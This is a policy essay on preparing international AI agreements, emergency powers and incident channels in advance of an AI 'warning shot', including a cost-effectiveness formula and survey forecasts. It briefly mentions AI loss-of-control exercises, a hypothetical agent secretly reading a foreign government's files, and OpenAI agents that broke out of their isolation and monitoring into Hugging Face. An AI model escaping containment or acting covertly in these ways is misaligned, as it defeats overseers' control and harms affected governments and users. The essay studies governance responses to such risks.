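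In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues examined how the US federal government would handle a loss of control over AI, the theft of a model's weights and a biological weapon made with AI's help. They recommended an emergency unit, a hotline staffed by AI experts, inspectors inside companies, agreed triggers and regular drills. Much of what they hoped to build on has since gone. According to gabsherm, the government revoked an order that directed agencies to evaluate AI safety risks, narrowed the AI Safety Institute's mission, and dissolved advisory bodies or let them go dormant. Players in RAND's 2025 exercise still thought the United States had no detailed response plan. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, which resembles the proposal for inspectors but is voluntary.

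Reporting deadlines also vary. California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but allows 15 days for most others. New York's 72-hour rule starts in January 2027. The EU's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. If an AI agent quietly read a foreign government's files, its developer might comply with the law at home and still report too late for a 24-hour international warning.

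Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare emergency powers that start automatically when a defined trigger occurs. Officials could then demand data from companies, restrict AI systems temporarily and open international channels, subject to courts and transparency rules. The European exercises support using triggers, because officials who had none spent time debating whether they faced a crisis. But RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, and powers that started every month would in practice be permanent, so the lowest trigger should only convene a meeting. China and the United States should also work out how their severity levels correspond, or one side may mistake the other's routine notice for an alarm.

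Drills would reveal such mismatches, but most published exercises involve one country or its allies. Girven of RAND counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a full-day exercise held in 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the American security institute IST, describes a simulation in which players representing US agencies had to interpret ambiguous signs of a loss of control at an AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough made this harder. The obvious next exercise would have Chinese participants playing their own government.

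### How a response goes wrong

Blaming the wrong party can do damage that a later correction does not undo. After COVID-19 began, the argument over the virus's origin fed political division and conspiracy theories. To reduce this risk, a government can separate the investigators from the officials who choose the response, and publish how confident the investigators are. It can also show the suspected government the evidence before publicly naming it, unless that would help an attacker.

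Emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, even when legislators plan for them to end. Congress gave many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers an expiry date of 2005, then made most permanent in 2006. It kept extending the others, including one the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, until they lapsed in March 2020. An expiry date is a weak safeguard by itself. A better rule for AI would end emergency powers after, say, 60 days unless legislators vote to renew them, and would require officials to report before each vote how they had used those powers.

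People who draft rules during a crisis can write them to suit themselves. According to gabsherm, Congress built the 2008 bank rescue largely around a three-page Treasury proposal that would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury secretary's decisions. Within two weeks, Congress had restored court review and added an inspector general and an oversight panel, so even a hurried legislature can improve a bad draft. Poorer countries had no such chance to change the international banking rules that followed. In an AI crisis, the developer may be the only party that understands its model, as the European officials found. Publishing the prepared draft long before a crisis gives outsiders time to object, and a compulsory review after a year lets excluded countries reopen it. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend regional crisis hubs and shared laboratories for countries that cannot investigate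 an incident themselves.

A military race could begin before anyone has chosen a module. Some players suspected China and wanted to move first in the Taiwan Strait. Real Chinese officials who saw such a move would probably prepare for war. The incident channel is the main safeguard, but it works only if leaders use it before ordering forces to move. Leaders could also tell the other side which measures are purely defensive, such as disconnecting a power grid, so that nobody mistakes them for preparations to attack.

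Finally, governments may sign a weak agreement and consider the matter closed. The non-binding action plan after Fukushima led to no stricter treaty. The White House accord of September 2026 might have a similar effect, although it has not stopped lawsuits or new bills. But a weak agreement can also be a first step. The Vienna convention on the ozone layer was one, partly because its negotiators had set a target date for a protocol. If governments will accept only a notification duty after a shock, the text should name the month in which they must meet again to negotiate limits.

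## Estimating whether the preparation is worth its cost

Drafts, drills, channels and monitoring devices take money and skilled people's time, and governments may never use most of them unless a shock comes. The work can be worth doing even if the sceptics are right that agreements aren't possible today, but funders have to estimate how much it would achieve and what else the same money and people could do.

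### The formula and two illustrative cases

The estimate needs four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that a suitable shock comes in time.
- *a* is the probability that a policy window then opens, so that the governments that matter are willing to sign a good agreement.
- *d* is the share of the prepared work that is still usable.
- *g* is how much the preparation, if all of it is usable, raises the chance that governments adopt a good agreement during the window.

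The product *p* × *a* × *d* × *g* is the gain in the chance of a good agreement, meaning one that makes an AI catastrophe clearly less likely. The chance that governments would reach such an agreement without help cancels out, because it is the same with and without preparation. Someone who thinks diplomats could write an adequate text in a few weeks should therefore choose a low *g*, even if they think agreement after a shock is very likely.

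The two cases below are illustrations, and nobody has measured the numbers in them. Both assume that the whole programme costs $250 million.

| | Optimistic case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, a suitable shock in time | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *a*, a window opens | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *d*, share of work still usable | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| *g*, difference preparation makes | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Gain in the chance of a good agreement | 0.54 percentage points | 0.009 percentage points |
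| Cost per percentage point | about $460 million | about $28 billion |
| What a good agreement must be worth to break even | about $46 billion | about $2.8 trillion |

The pessimistic case is sixty times worse, even though no single term differs by much more than a factor of three. So two reasonable people who disagree a little at every step can reach opposite conclusions about the whole programme.

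Halving any one of the four terms halves the gain, but in practice the most important term is the one people know least about. For an ambitious agreement that is probably *a*, which could be close to zero if a shock left in place the main obstacles sceptics point to. The next is *g*, because nine past crises cannot settle whether preparation makes a large difference. A funder has the most control over *d*. Keeping a full draft up to date costs about $100,000 a year, so spending $1 million over ten years might double the gain from the written part of the work.

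### Breaking even

An agreement with an even chance of preventing a $100 billion disaster is worth about $50 billion, which just covers the cost of preparation in the optimistic case. In the pessimistic case, the agreement would have to reduce the risk of a far larger catastrophe to justify the cost.

Some advocates have that kind of catastrophe in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Respondents estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 5 per cent if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and 1 per cent if it progresses slowly.

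A tenth of the world is about 800 million people. If a good agreement halved the 5 per cent risk, the preparation would save about 108,000 lives on average in the optimistic case, at $2,300 each, and 1,800 in the pessimistic case, at about $139,000 each. American government agencies usually consider a safety rule worthwhile if it costs less than about $13 million per life saved, and both cases fall well below that. The best global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, which is far less than the pessimistic case. If AI progress is slow, saving each life would cost five times as much.

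Estimates like these should not persuade anyone on their own. The assumption that an agreement halves the risk is a guess, and when 800 million lives are at stake, almost any activity with a tiny chance of helping will look cost-effective. Comparing preparation with other work on the same risk is more useful.

### How likely a suitable shock is

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happens, there is a one in four chance that it comes by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' 62 per cent by these chances gives roughly 16 per cent by 2031 and 31 per cent by 2035, the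 latter close to the optimistic *p* of 0.3.

But 50 deaths is a low threshold, which a single coach crash can reach. The forecasters counted transport accidents among the possible events, though they thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were more likely. An event that harms several countries and that people clearly blame on AI must be less likely than one that only meets the threshold. A *p* of 0.1 to 0.2 by 2035 seems a fairer reading of the survey, though that is a judgement.

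Other forecasts are higher, but they count less severe events. By January 2025, 135 people had answered the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* on the forecasting website Metaculus, giving a 75 per cent chance of an event that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A smaller group of 36 gave a 25 per cent chance when the threshold was 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Most of the difference probably comes from expensive failures that kill nobody. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers and cost large American companies an estimated $5 billion, but it did not lead to a treaty.

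Experts have given even higher estimates. In late 2025, 272 specialists rated 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), over three rounds in which they saw one another's reasoning. The panel thought that if organisations carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They gave the highest chance, 21.5 per cent, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

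The specialists' estimate for that single risk is higher than the 16 per cent that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied for *any* AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The two groups answered different questions. The specialists could count losses that build up slowly and damage to democracy, and Saeri and colleagues averaged the answers, so a few very high guesses could pull the result up. They also say the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Since only a fairly sudden event is likely to open a policy window, the Forecasting Research Institute's lower figure is the better guide to *p*.

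Prediction markets with few traders deserve even less weight. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, which compares forecasts on Metaculus and the play-money site Manifold, gives an example in which traders put a 55 per cent chance on an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56 per cent chance on one that kills at least 10,000. These forecasts are inconsistent, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

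### Whether a window would open

No forecast estimates *a* directly, but several come close. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey of 350 foreign policy experts, found that more than 70 per cent thought a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent by 2035. Only 9 per cent expected an accident to matter little. The 70 per cent figure can't be used as *a*, because governance could become more coherent without a binding agreement. More than 80 per cent of the experts expected governance to stay fragmented. They thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement, which CFR calls a dim prospect.

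Metaculus forecasters have been more doubtful that a disaster would lead to an adequate policy response. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) asks whether the response would be insufficient. In February 2025, 22 forecasters put the chance of that at 69 per cent. By August the figure was 78 per cent, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. That leaves a 22 to 31 per cent chance of an adequate response, after a disaster far worse than most that forecasters expect.

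Treaty forecasts depend heavily on wording and date. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* stood at 35 per cent for a treaty signed by the United States and China before 2030, and 58 per cent for one signed before 2035. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) stood at 19 per cent for before 2030 and 30 per cent for before 2035 in July 2025, and at 16 and 25 per cent a month later. If half of that 25 per cent chance comes from treaties that follow a shock, and a shock by 2035 has a 31 per cent chance, *a* would have to be at least 0.4. But a treaty that only monitors AI would count, and the forecasts are more than a year old.

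In 2023, a researcher studying a possible US-Chinese agreement on dangerous training runs made a more careful estimate, assuming that leaders and the public in both countries were already very worried about extreme risks and that at least ten specialists were working for the agreement. Under those conditions, the researcher gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted, and a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would then follow, which makes the chance of both about 40 per cent. If a shock caused that much worry half the time, *a* would be about 0.2.

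### Taking the sceptics' obstacles one at a time

The sceptics' reasons for pessimism about an agreement today are also the best guide to estimating *a*, because a shock would remove some of those reasons but not others.

A shock would almost certainly end inattention for a while. It would probably also reduce doubt about the danger, but less than advocates hope, because the sceptics Tetlock and colleagues questioned would barely have changed their minds after 100,000 deaths.

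Company opposition may be a smaller obstacle than it looks, even before a shock. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which closed shortly before the order, gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. So governments can bind companies when they want to. But the American order treated foreign users as the danger, which doesn't bode well for an international agreement.

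Smaller states want access to AI, and the UN works by consensus. Both obstacles would remain after a shock, but two or three governments could begin without the others.

Verification is harder. A shock cannot produce monitoring equipment, though it may make governments more willing to let inspectors in. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a reason to expect that willingness to be more limited where AI is used for hacking. Inspectors can count stored explosives without making them less useful, but cyber weapons depend on secrecy, so a state that disclosed them to a rival would make them largely useless. A shock also would not give any institution the power to punish the United States or China for cheating.

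A duty to warn other countries of AI incidents faces only the easier obstacles, so an *a* of 0.3 seems defensible for it. Verified limits on development face all the obstacles, so 0.05 may be more accurate for them, although they would be worth far more if governments adopted them.

### When fear outweighs rivalry

Rivalry is the hardest obstacle to judge because a shock can weaken or strengthen it. Two formal models help explain when each would happen.

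*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines when two countries would keep an agreement on AI development. If winning the race is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and racing carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the agreement holds unless one side thinks it has more than about a 74 per cent chance of winning by breaking it.

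The figure fits a simple comparison in which cooperation is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A country that defects escapes catastrophe nine times in ten and then wins with probability *w*, so defecting is worth 0.9 × 1.5 × *w*, which is less than 1 when *w* is below 0.74. If a shock raised the perceived risk of catastrophe to 30 per cent, a country would defect only if it was more than 95 per cent sure of winning. But suppose the shock also showed how powerful the technology was, as Sputnik did, and governments came to value winning at 3. A country would then defect if it thought its chance of winning was above about 48 per cent, and the agreement would be less stable than before the shock.

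*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) describes similar thresholds. When a country thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing becomes its best choice. When both countries are below their thresholds, each fears being overtaken more than it fears disaster, so they race even if both expect the race to end badly. The model also includes a case where the leader pauses out of fear. If governments behave like this, a moderate shock might not change their decisions, while a slightly worse one could lead them to pause.

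Both models assume that each country acts as one and calculates well, which is less true of real governments. Even so, the models give some reason to think that preparation can affect *a* as well as *g*. Inspections that catch cheating early reduce the cheater's chance of winning, so a government that wants an agreement but fears being deceived could sign one more safely.

### Where the simple formula goes wrong

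The four terms are not independent, and the easiest mistake is to take them from different events. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a mild shock, which opens a window 2 per cent of the time, and a 5 per cent chance of a severe one, which opens a window 40 per cent of the time. The chance of a window is 0.5 × 0.02 plus 0.05 × 0.4, or 3 per cent. Multiplying the likelihood of the mild shock by the severe shock's chance of opening a window would give 20 per cent, almost seven times the correct figure.

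Rapid AI progress also makes shocks more likely and makes drafts go out of date sooner, so the share of the work still usable when a shock comes will tend to be lower than its average over the years. If governments are extremely frightened, they may put hundreds of lawyers and engineers to work at once, which makes earlier preparation matter less. Preparation probably makes the most difference when governments want an agreement but not badly enough to start from nothing.

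A shock may also come too late. The researcher who put the chance of serious negotiations at 40 per cent expected about four years to pass between widespread alarm and a signature, with a plausible range of two to eight. The estimate started from how long past treaties took to negotiate. Nuclear arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow took 3.4 years on average, and multilateral agreements since 1945 took 2.9. Both averages are far longer than the five months governments needed after Chernobyl. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that verified limits are easiest to agree on before any country has pulled far ahead, so after a late shock the leading country may be unwilling to accept them.

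Preparation might also help by shortening negotiations, a benefit the formula leaves out. Suppose an agreement has to be in place by 2035 to be useful. If negotiations take four years, only a shock before 2031 counts, and the chance of one is about 16 per cent on the experts' figures. If preparation cut negotiations to two years, a shock before 2033 would count, and the chance would rise to about 23 per cent, assuming it grows linearly between the experts' two dates. Shortening the negotiations would then be worth about as much as raising *p* by half.

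But *g* can be negative, because hurried ministers may adopt a prepared text that is worse than the one they would have written, or reject the whole subject because the text looks like a rival's scheme. If preparation has a 70 per cent chance of raising the odds of a good agreement by ten points and a 30 per cent chance of lowering them by the same amount, the average gain is four points instead of ten, and the optimistic case falls from 0.54 to about 0.22 percentage points. A poor draft from one side's campaigners probably carries more of this risk than a tested network device or a working telephone line.

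### What pays off without a shock

Governments sometimes reach agreements without a crisis, as they did with the Kigali Amendment, and preparation would help then too. For pessimists about shocks, this benefit may be the larger part of the value. In the pessimistic case, preparation gains only 0.009 percentage points through a shock. It would gain another 0.009 points if governments also had a 1 per cent chance of becoming willing to agree without one.

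Other benefits do not depend on an agreement. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has never come into force. The organisation preparing to verify it spends about $130 million a year, and its sensors have detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. It also sends data to tsunami warning centres. A register of AI chips could similarly help governments enforce their own export rules, and officials who had practised cutting off a runaway AI agent could use the skill after an ordinary hacking attack. A joint drill with Chinese engineers is useful if it prevents one misunderstanding.

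The more an item depends on a particular agreement, the less useful it is without that agreement. An inspection protocol for a global limit on training, for example, has almost no use until governments accept a limit. Someone who doubts that a crisis will come should start with incident reporting and drills, because their domestic benefits can justify paying for them.

Forecasters do not expect harm alone to bring treaties in neighbouring fields either. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) gave a 5 per cent chance that the country would sign a treaty banning autonomous weapons before 2031. Forecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance that small armed drones known as "slaughterbots" would kill at least 50 people outside a war by 2035. The dates differ, but the forecasts are a reason to avoid budgets that pay off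 only if harm leads to a treaty.

### What else the money and people could do

Nobody seems to have published a total for spending on preparing AI agreements. In 2023 about 100 people worked on AI governance with extreme risks in mind, and the researcher quoted above thought that about eight of them should work on international agreements, rising to 20 or 30 if an exceptional opportunity appeared. Eight people at $200,000 each would cost $1.6 million a year. The $250 million in the illustrative cases would pay 125 people for ten years, more than the whole field had in 2023, so the work might run short of experienced people before it ran short of money.

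The $250 million is not one purchase. The table divides it, with invented shares, and keeps the optimistic values for *p*, *a* and *d*.

| Kind of preparation | Cost over ten years | Assumed *g* | Gain | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts, kept up to date | $1 million | 0.01 | 0.05 points | $19 million |
| Channels and drills | $10 million | 0.02 | 0.11 points | $93 million |
| Verification research and testing | $239 million | 0.07 | 0.38 points | $630 million |

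Drafts look like the best value because they are cheap. Even in the pessimistic case they would cost about $1.1 billion per point, compared with $28 billion for the programme as a whole. Verification looks worse with a realistic *a*, since it matters mostly for limits on development. With an *a* of 0.05, it costs about $3.8 billion per point, and it would have to lead to an agreement worth six times as much to be as good a purchase as the table suggests. That is possible, because a promise to report incidents, unlike a limit on development, would do little to stop a dangerous training run.

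The strongest alternative to preparation is technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems reliable and controllable. It can help whether or not a shock comes and whatever governments do. In the optimistic case, preparation removes about one part in 370 of the 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. Technical research that cost the same would be better if it removed more than that, and an enthusiast could easily believe it would. In the pessimistic case, it would only have to remove more than one part in 22,000, which almost any useful research would do.

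The comparison is less direct for people than for money, because a treaty lawyer or a former diplomat cannot easily become a machine-learning researcher. But an engineer who could build tamper-proof chips might otherwise help laboratories protect their models from theft, which is also valuable. Technical research also does little about the pressure to race. The panel that Saeri and colleagues consulted rated competition between developers or states as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities, though it expected practical mitigations to bring the chance of catastrophe from competition below 10 per cent.

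Pressing for agreement now competes with preparation for the same people, but much of the work serves both. People who believe the forecast of a 16 per cent chance of a US-Chinese treaty by 2030 should press harder than the sceptics advise, because a sizeable part of that chance does not depend on a shock. Those who think the chance is near zero should worry more about reputation, because officials who have heard a specialist demand an impossible agreement for five years may not call that person once it becomes possible.

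A funder who cannot decide between the two cases need not commit the $250 million at once. Drafts, drills and contacts could start for about $11 million over ten years. For verification, the funder could first pay for the parts that take longest to develop, such as devices that engineers from both countries have tried to break, and leave mass production to governments, which would have far more money than any foundation after a serious shock.

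## Guarding against complacency while preparing

Drafts, drills and contacts are cheap, but they could still do harm if they led people to do less now. Critics who make this charge are usually making one or more of four claims:

- People relax because they expect a crisis to do the persuading.
- Officials use "after a crisis" as a reason to put off decisions.
- Advocates come to hope for harm.
- Money and staff move from present negotiations to work on a contingency.

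Any of these could be true without the others, and each calls for a different safeguard.

### Why some campaigners distrust warning shots

Campaigners for a pause in AI development have made the fullest case against relying on a shock. They argue first that hoping for a disaster is callous, because their purpose is to prevent disasters, and that it distracts them by making them look for the benefits of failure.

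The campaigners next argue that an event, even a disaster, works as a warning only if it supplies evidence that a person already knew would confirm the danger, the person recognises it quickly, and it points to something the person can do. One campaigner gives the example of ChatGPT. This campaigner knew why many linguists thought a machine could not learn to converse without built-in rules of grammar, so the first conversation with the chatbot was a shock and led within months to a new career. Most users had no such expectations and just enjoyed the product. The campaigners also cite the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. People had long treated it as a milestone, but when models began to pass versions of it, specialists argued over whether the tests had been done properly, and the public moved on.

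People acquire those expectations through petitions, meetings and long conversations, which is the work campaigners would do if no disaster were coming. Advocates therefore benefit from a shock roughly in proportion to the persuading they have already done, and those who wait for a shock to change people's minds will gain very little from it.

This is a strong argument against waiting and for preparing the public, but it is less relevant to other kinds of preparation. Ordinary campaigning doesn't include building tamper-proof chip enclosures or testing a hotline, so the work needed depends on whether a crisis is likely.

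Some readers replied that the argument attacks a weak version of the idea of policy windows. They said that someone who expects such windows would act differently in at least three ways: keeping proposals ready, building relationships before asking for anything, and avoiding statements that would damage their credibility now but sound reasonable in a crisis. The first two fit easily with campaigning. The third conflicts with it, because if specialists stay quiet to remain credible, fewer people will be able to understand the crisis when it comes.

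### Reasons not to wait

The last of the eight criteria for warning shots, that a response is available, gives one reason not to wait. The criteria also cover whether governments have already tried easier policies and found them inadequate. If nobody has tried voluntary promises before a crisis, ministers will probably start with those. Pressing for modest measures now can therefore make stronger ones easier to adopt later, even if the modest ones fail.

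Delay may also make it harder to respond to an incident. If hospitals, banks and ministries come to depend on an AI system, switching it off could do them more harm than the incident did, which would give them a reason to settle for a patch.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe two excuses for inaction that an alarm can give people. Some say the time to act is after a later alarm. Others say that, now that people have been warned, things will probably be fine without their help. A finished treaty draft could also prompt the second excuse, because a minister may assume that the experts are handling the problem.

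UN Secretary-General António Guterres has made the most prominent appeal against delay. When he presented the Scientific Panel's first report on 1 July 2026, he told governments "do not wait", according to Gokmen's *UN chief urges countries to push for joint AI rules without delay* (2026). He argued that the further AI advances without shared rules, the less influence governments and the public will have over the outcome. Yoshua Bengio added that AI was outpacing governments' ability to adapt, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). If both are right, governments that wait will be in a weaker position even if an opportunity for agreement comes later.

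In mid-September, several heads of AI companies had just called for a slower pace, and leaders from the UN's 193 members were about to gather in New York. On 16 September a reporter asked Guterres whether this was the perfect moment for a summit on AI. He replied that there was no time to prepare one properly, but that a serious summit would make sense "at the right moment", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. Officials can use a phrase like that to postpone something indefinitely. But the episode also supports the case for preparing in advance, because an opportunity arrived within days and nobody had a meeting ready.

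On 24 November Guterres told the Security Council that governments must use the Panel and the Global Dialogue to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks. He also wanted them to work towards a framework with independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Most of these measures are also on the list of things to prepare for a crisis.

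### How the advocates of preparation reply

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that if governments wait for voluntary restraint, rules will come too late or not at all, and that if they wait for a crisis without preparing, some rules will come but may be "badly designed and prone to failure". Several of their recommendations apply immediately. They want AI developers to build in shutdown mechanisms urgently, and outside groups to use AI systems' public interfaces to monitor their behavior, which would give governments a partial view while fuller monitoring remains politically impossible.

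Even so, a minister who wanted an excuse to skip a summit could quote Wilkinson and colleagues accurately. In arguing for preparation, they say that better-designed summits and clearer principles will not solve the problem, and that binding global measures to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis are "decades away at best".

Some advocates of a 72-hour playbook are more careful. They say that the best strategies for governing AI would work even if no warning shot ever happened, and that relying heavily on one is a common failing in their field. That is the right standard, but few items on their own list meet it. A plan for the first three days after a shock is useless without one, unless people also rehearse it for smaller incidents.

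It is unclear whether the promise of a later agreement has ever led officials to put one off. President Trump did not need a future crisis as an excuse to oppose global rules in 2026. In the week of Guterres's press conference, he called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX". The voluntary guidelines that followed Three Mile Island are a more troubling case. They helped the negotiators of 1986, but they may also have made it easier for governments to go without a convention until then. The record is not enough to determine which effect was larger.

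### Hoping for a shock

Preparing for a shock does not require wanting one, but some people who work on AI risk, such as John Sherman, have said they hope for a warning shot. They may reason that a small disaster is better than a large one. Someone could prefer a small disaster without being callous if it were the only way to prevent human extinction, but nobody can know that beforehand, and many past disasters led to no agreement. Opponents also ask how they would justify this hope to the victims' families, since supporters would have to say they had expected the public to be too slow to understand a plain explanation.

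Some people also argue that AI will become safe the way flying became very safe, through detailed study of accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only if engineers understand their machine well enough to find the fault. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually trains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what caused it. But the contrast is weaker for some AI accidents, since investigators could list the ordinary failures in isolating and monitoring OpenAI's agents before they broke into Hugging Face.

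Hope for a crisis can also influence people who would never admit to it. An institute set up to prepare for a crisis will look more valuable after each bad incident, so its staff may exaggerate a minor failure or feel less urgency about preventing the next incident. The playbook's advocates felt the need to say that they were not asking anyone to cause a warning shot. Talking about policy windows instead of disasters helps a little, because an election, a wave of job losses or a striking new product can open a window without any deaths.

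### Does a fallback make people relax?

Nobody seems to have tested whether preparing an AI agreement weakens efforts to reach one now. Researchers have studied a similar worry about geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. For years many scientists avoided discussing it because they feared that people would see it as insurance against climate change and care less about cutting emissions. Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because they are insured.

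*Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* (Corner and Pidgeon, 2014) reports a survey, carried out in the summer of 2013, of 610 people chosen to represent the British public. Everyone read a factsheet that presented geoengineering as a third option beside cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate. It ended with a quotation from an invented scientist. In one version he warned that a "Plan B" would distract from cutting emissions. In another he welcomed geoengineering because people could go on driving and flying. A control version was neutral. Participants rated how convincing he was, whether geoengineering would make them, other people or politicians do less about climate change, and whether it made the risks seem worse than they had thought.

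Participants found the argument warning about geoengineering more convincing than the one welcoming it. Those who doubted climate change, or who held self-enhancing values such as wealth and power, were more likely to say that geoengineering would reduce their own motivation to act on climate change. But every participant had read about geoengineering, so the experiment cannot show how learning about it affects people. People are also not always good at predicting their own behaviour.

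Experiments comparing informed and uninformed people have found opposite effects. Corner and Pidgeon cite one in which people who learned about geoengineering became slightly more concerned about climate change than a control group. In a German experiment that Christine Merk and colleagues reported in 2016, more than 650 people could pay to offset carbon emissions. Those who had first read about spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere offset more than those who had not, apparently because the idea alarmed them. In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues reported the opposite pattern among 984 American adults. Reading about some ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air made climate change seem less threatening, which lowered support for cutting emissions, although other effects partly counteracted this.

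These results may mean that a frightening fallback makes people try harder and a reassuring one makes them relax. For AI, "we may get rules only after many people have died" is a frightening fallback, and "a treaty is ready when we need it" is a reassuring one. This is an inference from a few experiments on another subject, but following it would do no harm. People who present a draft agreement could also say which parts would not work yet.

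The experiments probably apply only weakly to treaty preparation. Geoengineering might cool the planet, whereas a draft treaty does nothing until governments sign it, so it gives people less reason to relax. The participants were also members of the public, while the worry about complacency mostly concerns officials and a few hundred specialists. Corner and Pidgeon treat the risk that politicians will divert money and effort as a separate matter, and a public survey can measure only what people expect politicians to do. They do cite studies that suggest moral hazard elsewhere in politics, where rebel groups that expect foreign intervention adopt riskier strategies, which increases total deaths.

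Adaptation to climate change may be a closer comparison. People once feared that discussing sea walls and drought-resistant crops would distract governments from cutting emissions, but today hardly anyone objects to such discussions. This shows that a taboo can disappear, but the fear may still have been right, because nobody knows how far governments would have cut emissions if adaptation had not been discussed.

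### A working test

Funders and institutes can watch for complacency without first settling how common it is. The signs and rules below are suggestions.

| Sign that preparation has become waiting | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| A product has no use until a shock comes | Before paying for it, name someone outside the organisation who will use it within a year |
| Staff answer "after a crisis" when asked what governments should do | Always have one request that a government could grant this year |
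| Nobody outside has criticised the draft for a year | Show it annually to people who advise officials in both Washington and Beijing, and write down their objections |
| Staff treat bad news as good for the programme | Pass on at once anything that could prevent an incident, even if it weakens the case for funding |
| Small incidents get no response because a bigger one will come | Use each serious incident to test a plan or a module, and publish what failed |
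| New posts draw people out of current talks | Ask what each recruit was doing before, and leave negotiators where they are |

The first rule, which asks for a named user outside the organisation, does the most to prevent complacency. A notification module passes because governments could discuss it at the Global Dialogue in May 2027. A device for checking chips passes if an export control office agrees to try it. An inspection protocol for a worldwide limit on training would usually fail. Its drafters could say that they use it to persuade people, but the rule doesn't count that use because almost any document would then pass.

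Without exceptions, the rule would also exclude preparations that governments would need only in the worst case, such as a plan for shutting down large data centres in several countries at once. A funder could set aside a fixed share of its budget for these, perhaps a fifth, and require a drill for each so that somebody at least tries it.

A foundation that funds both current talks and crisis planning should keep separate budgets for them. With a single budget, money will tend to move to planning whenever the talks go badly, because the plans won't be tested until a crisis comes. Separate budgets, with a written reason required for any transfer, would make the shift visible. The foundation should also decide at the start what would end the planning grant, for example two years in which no official has used, tested or criticised anything the grant paid for.
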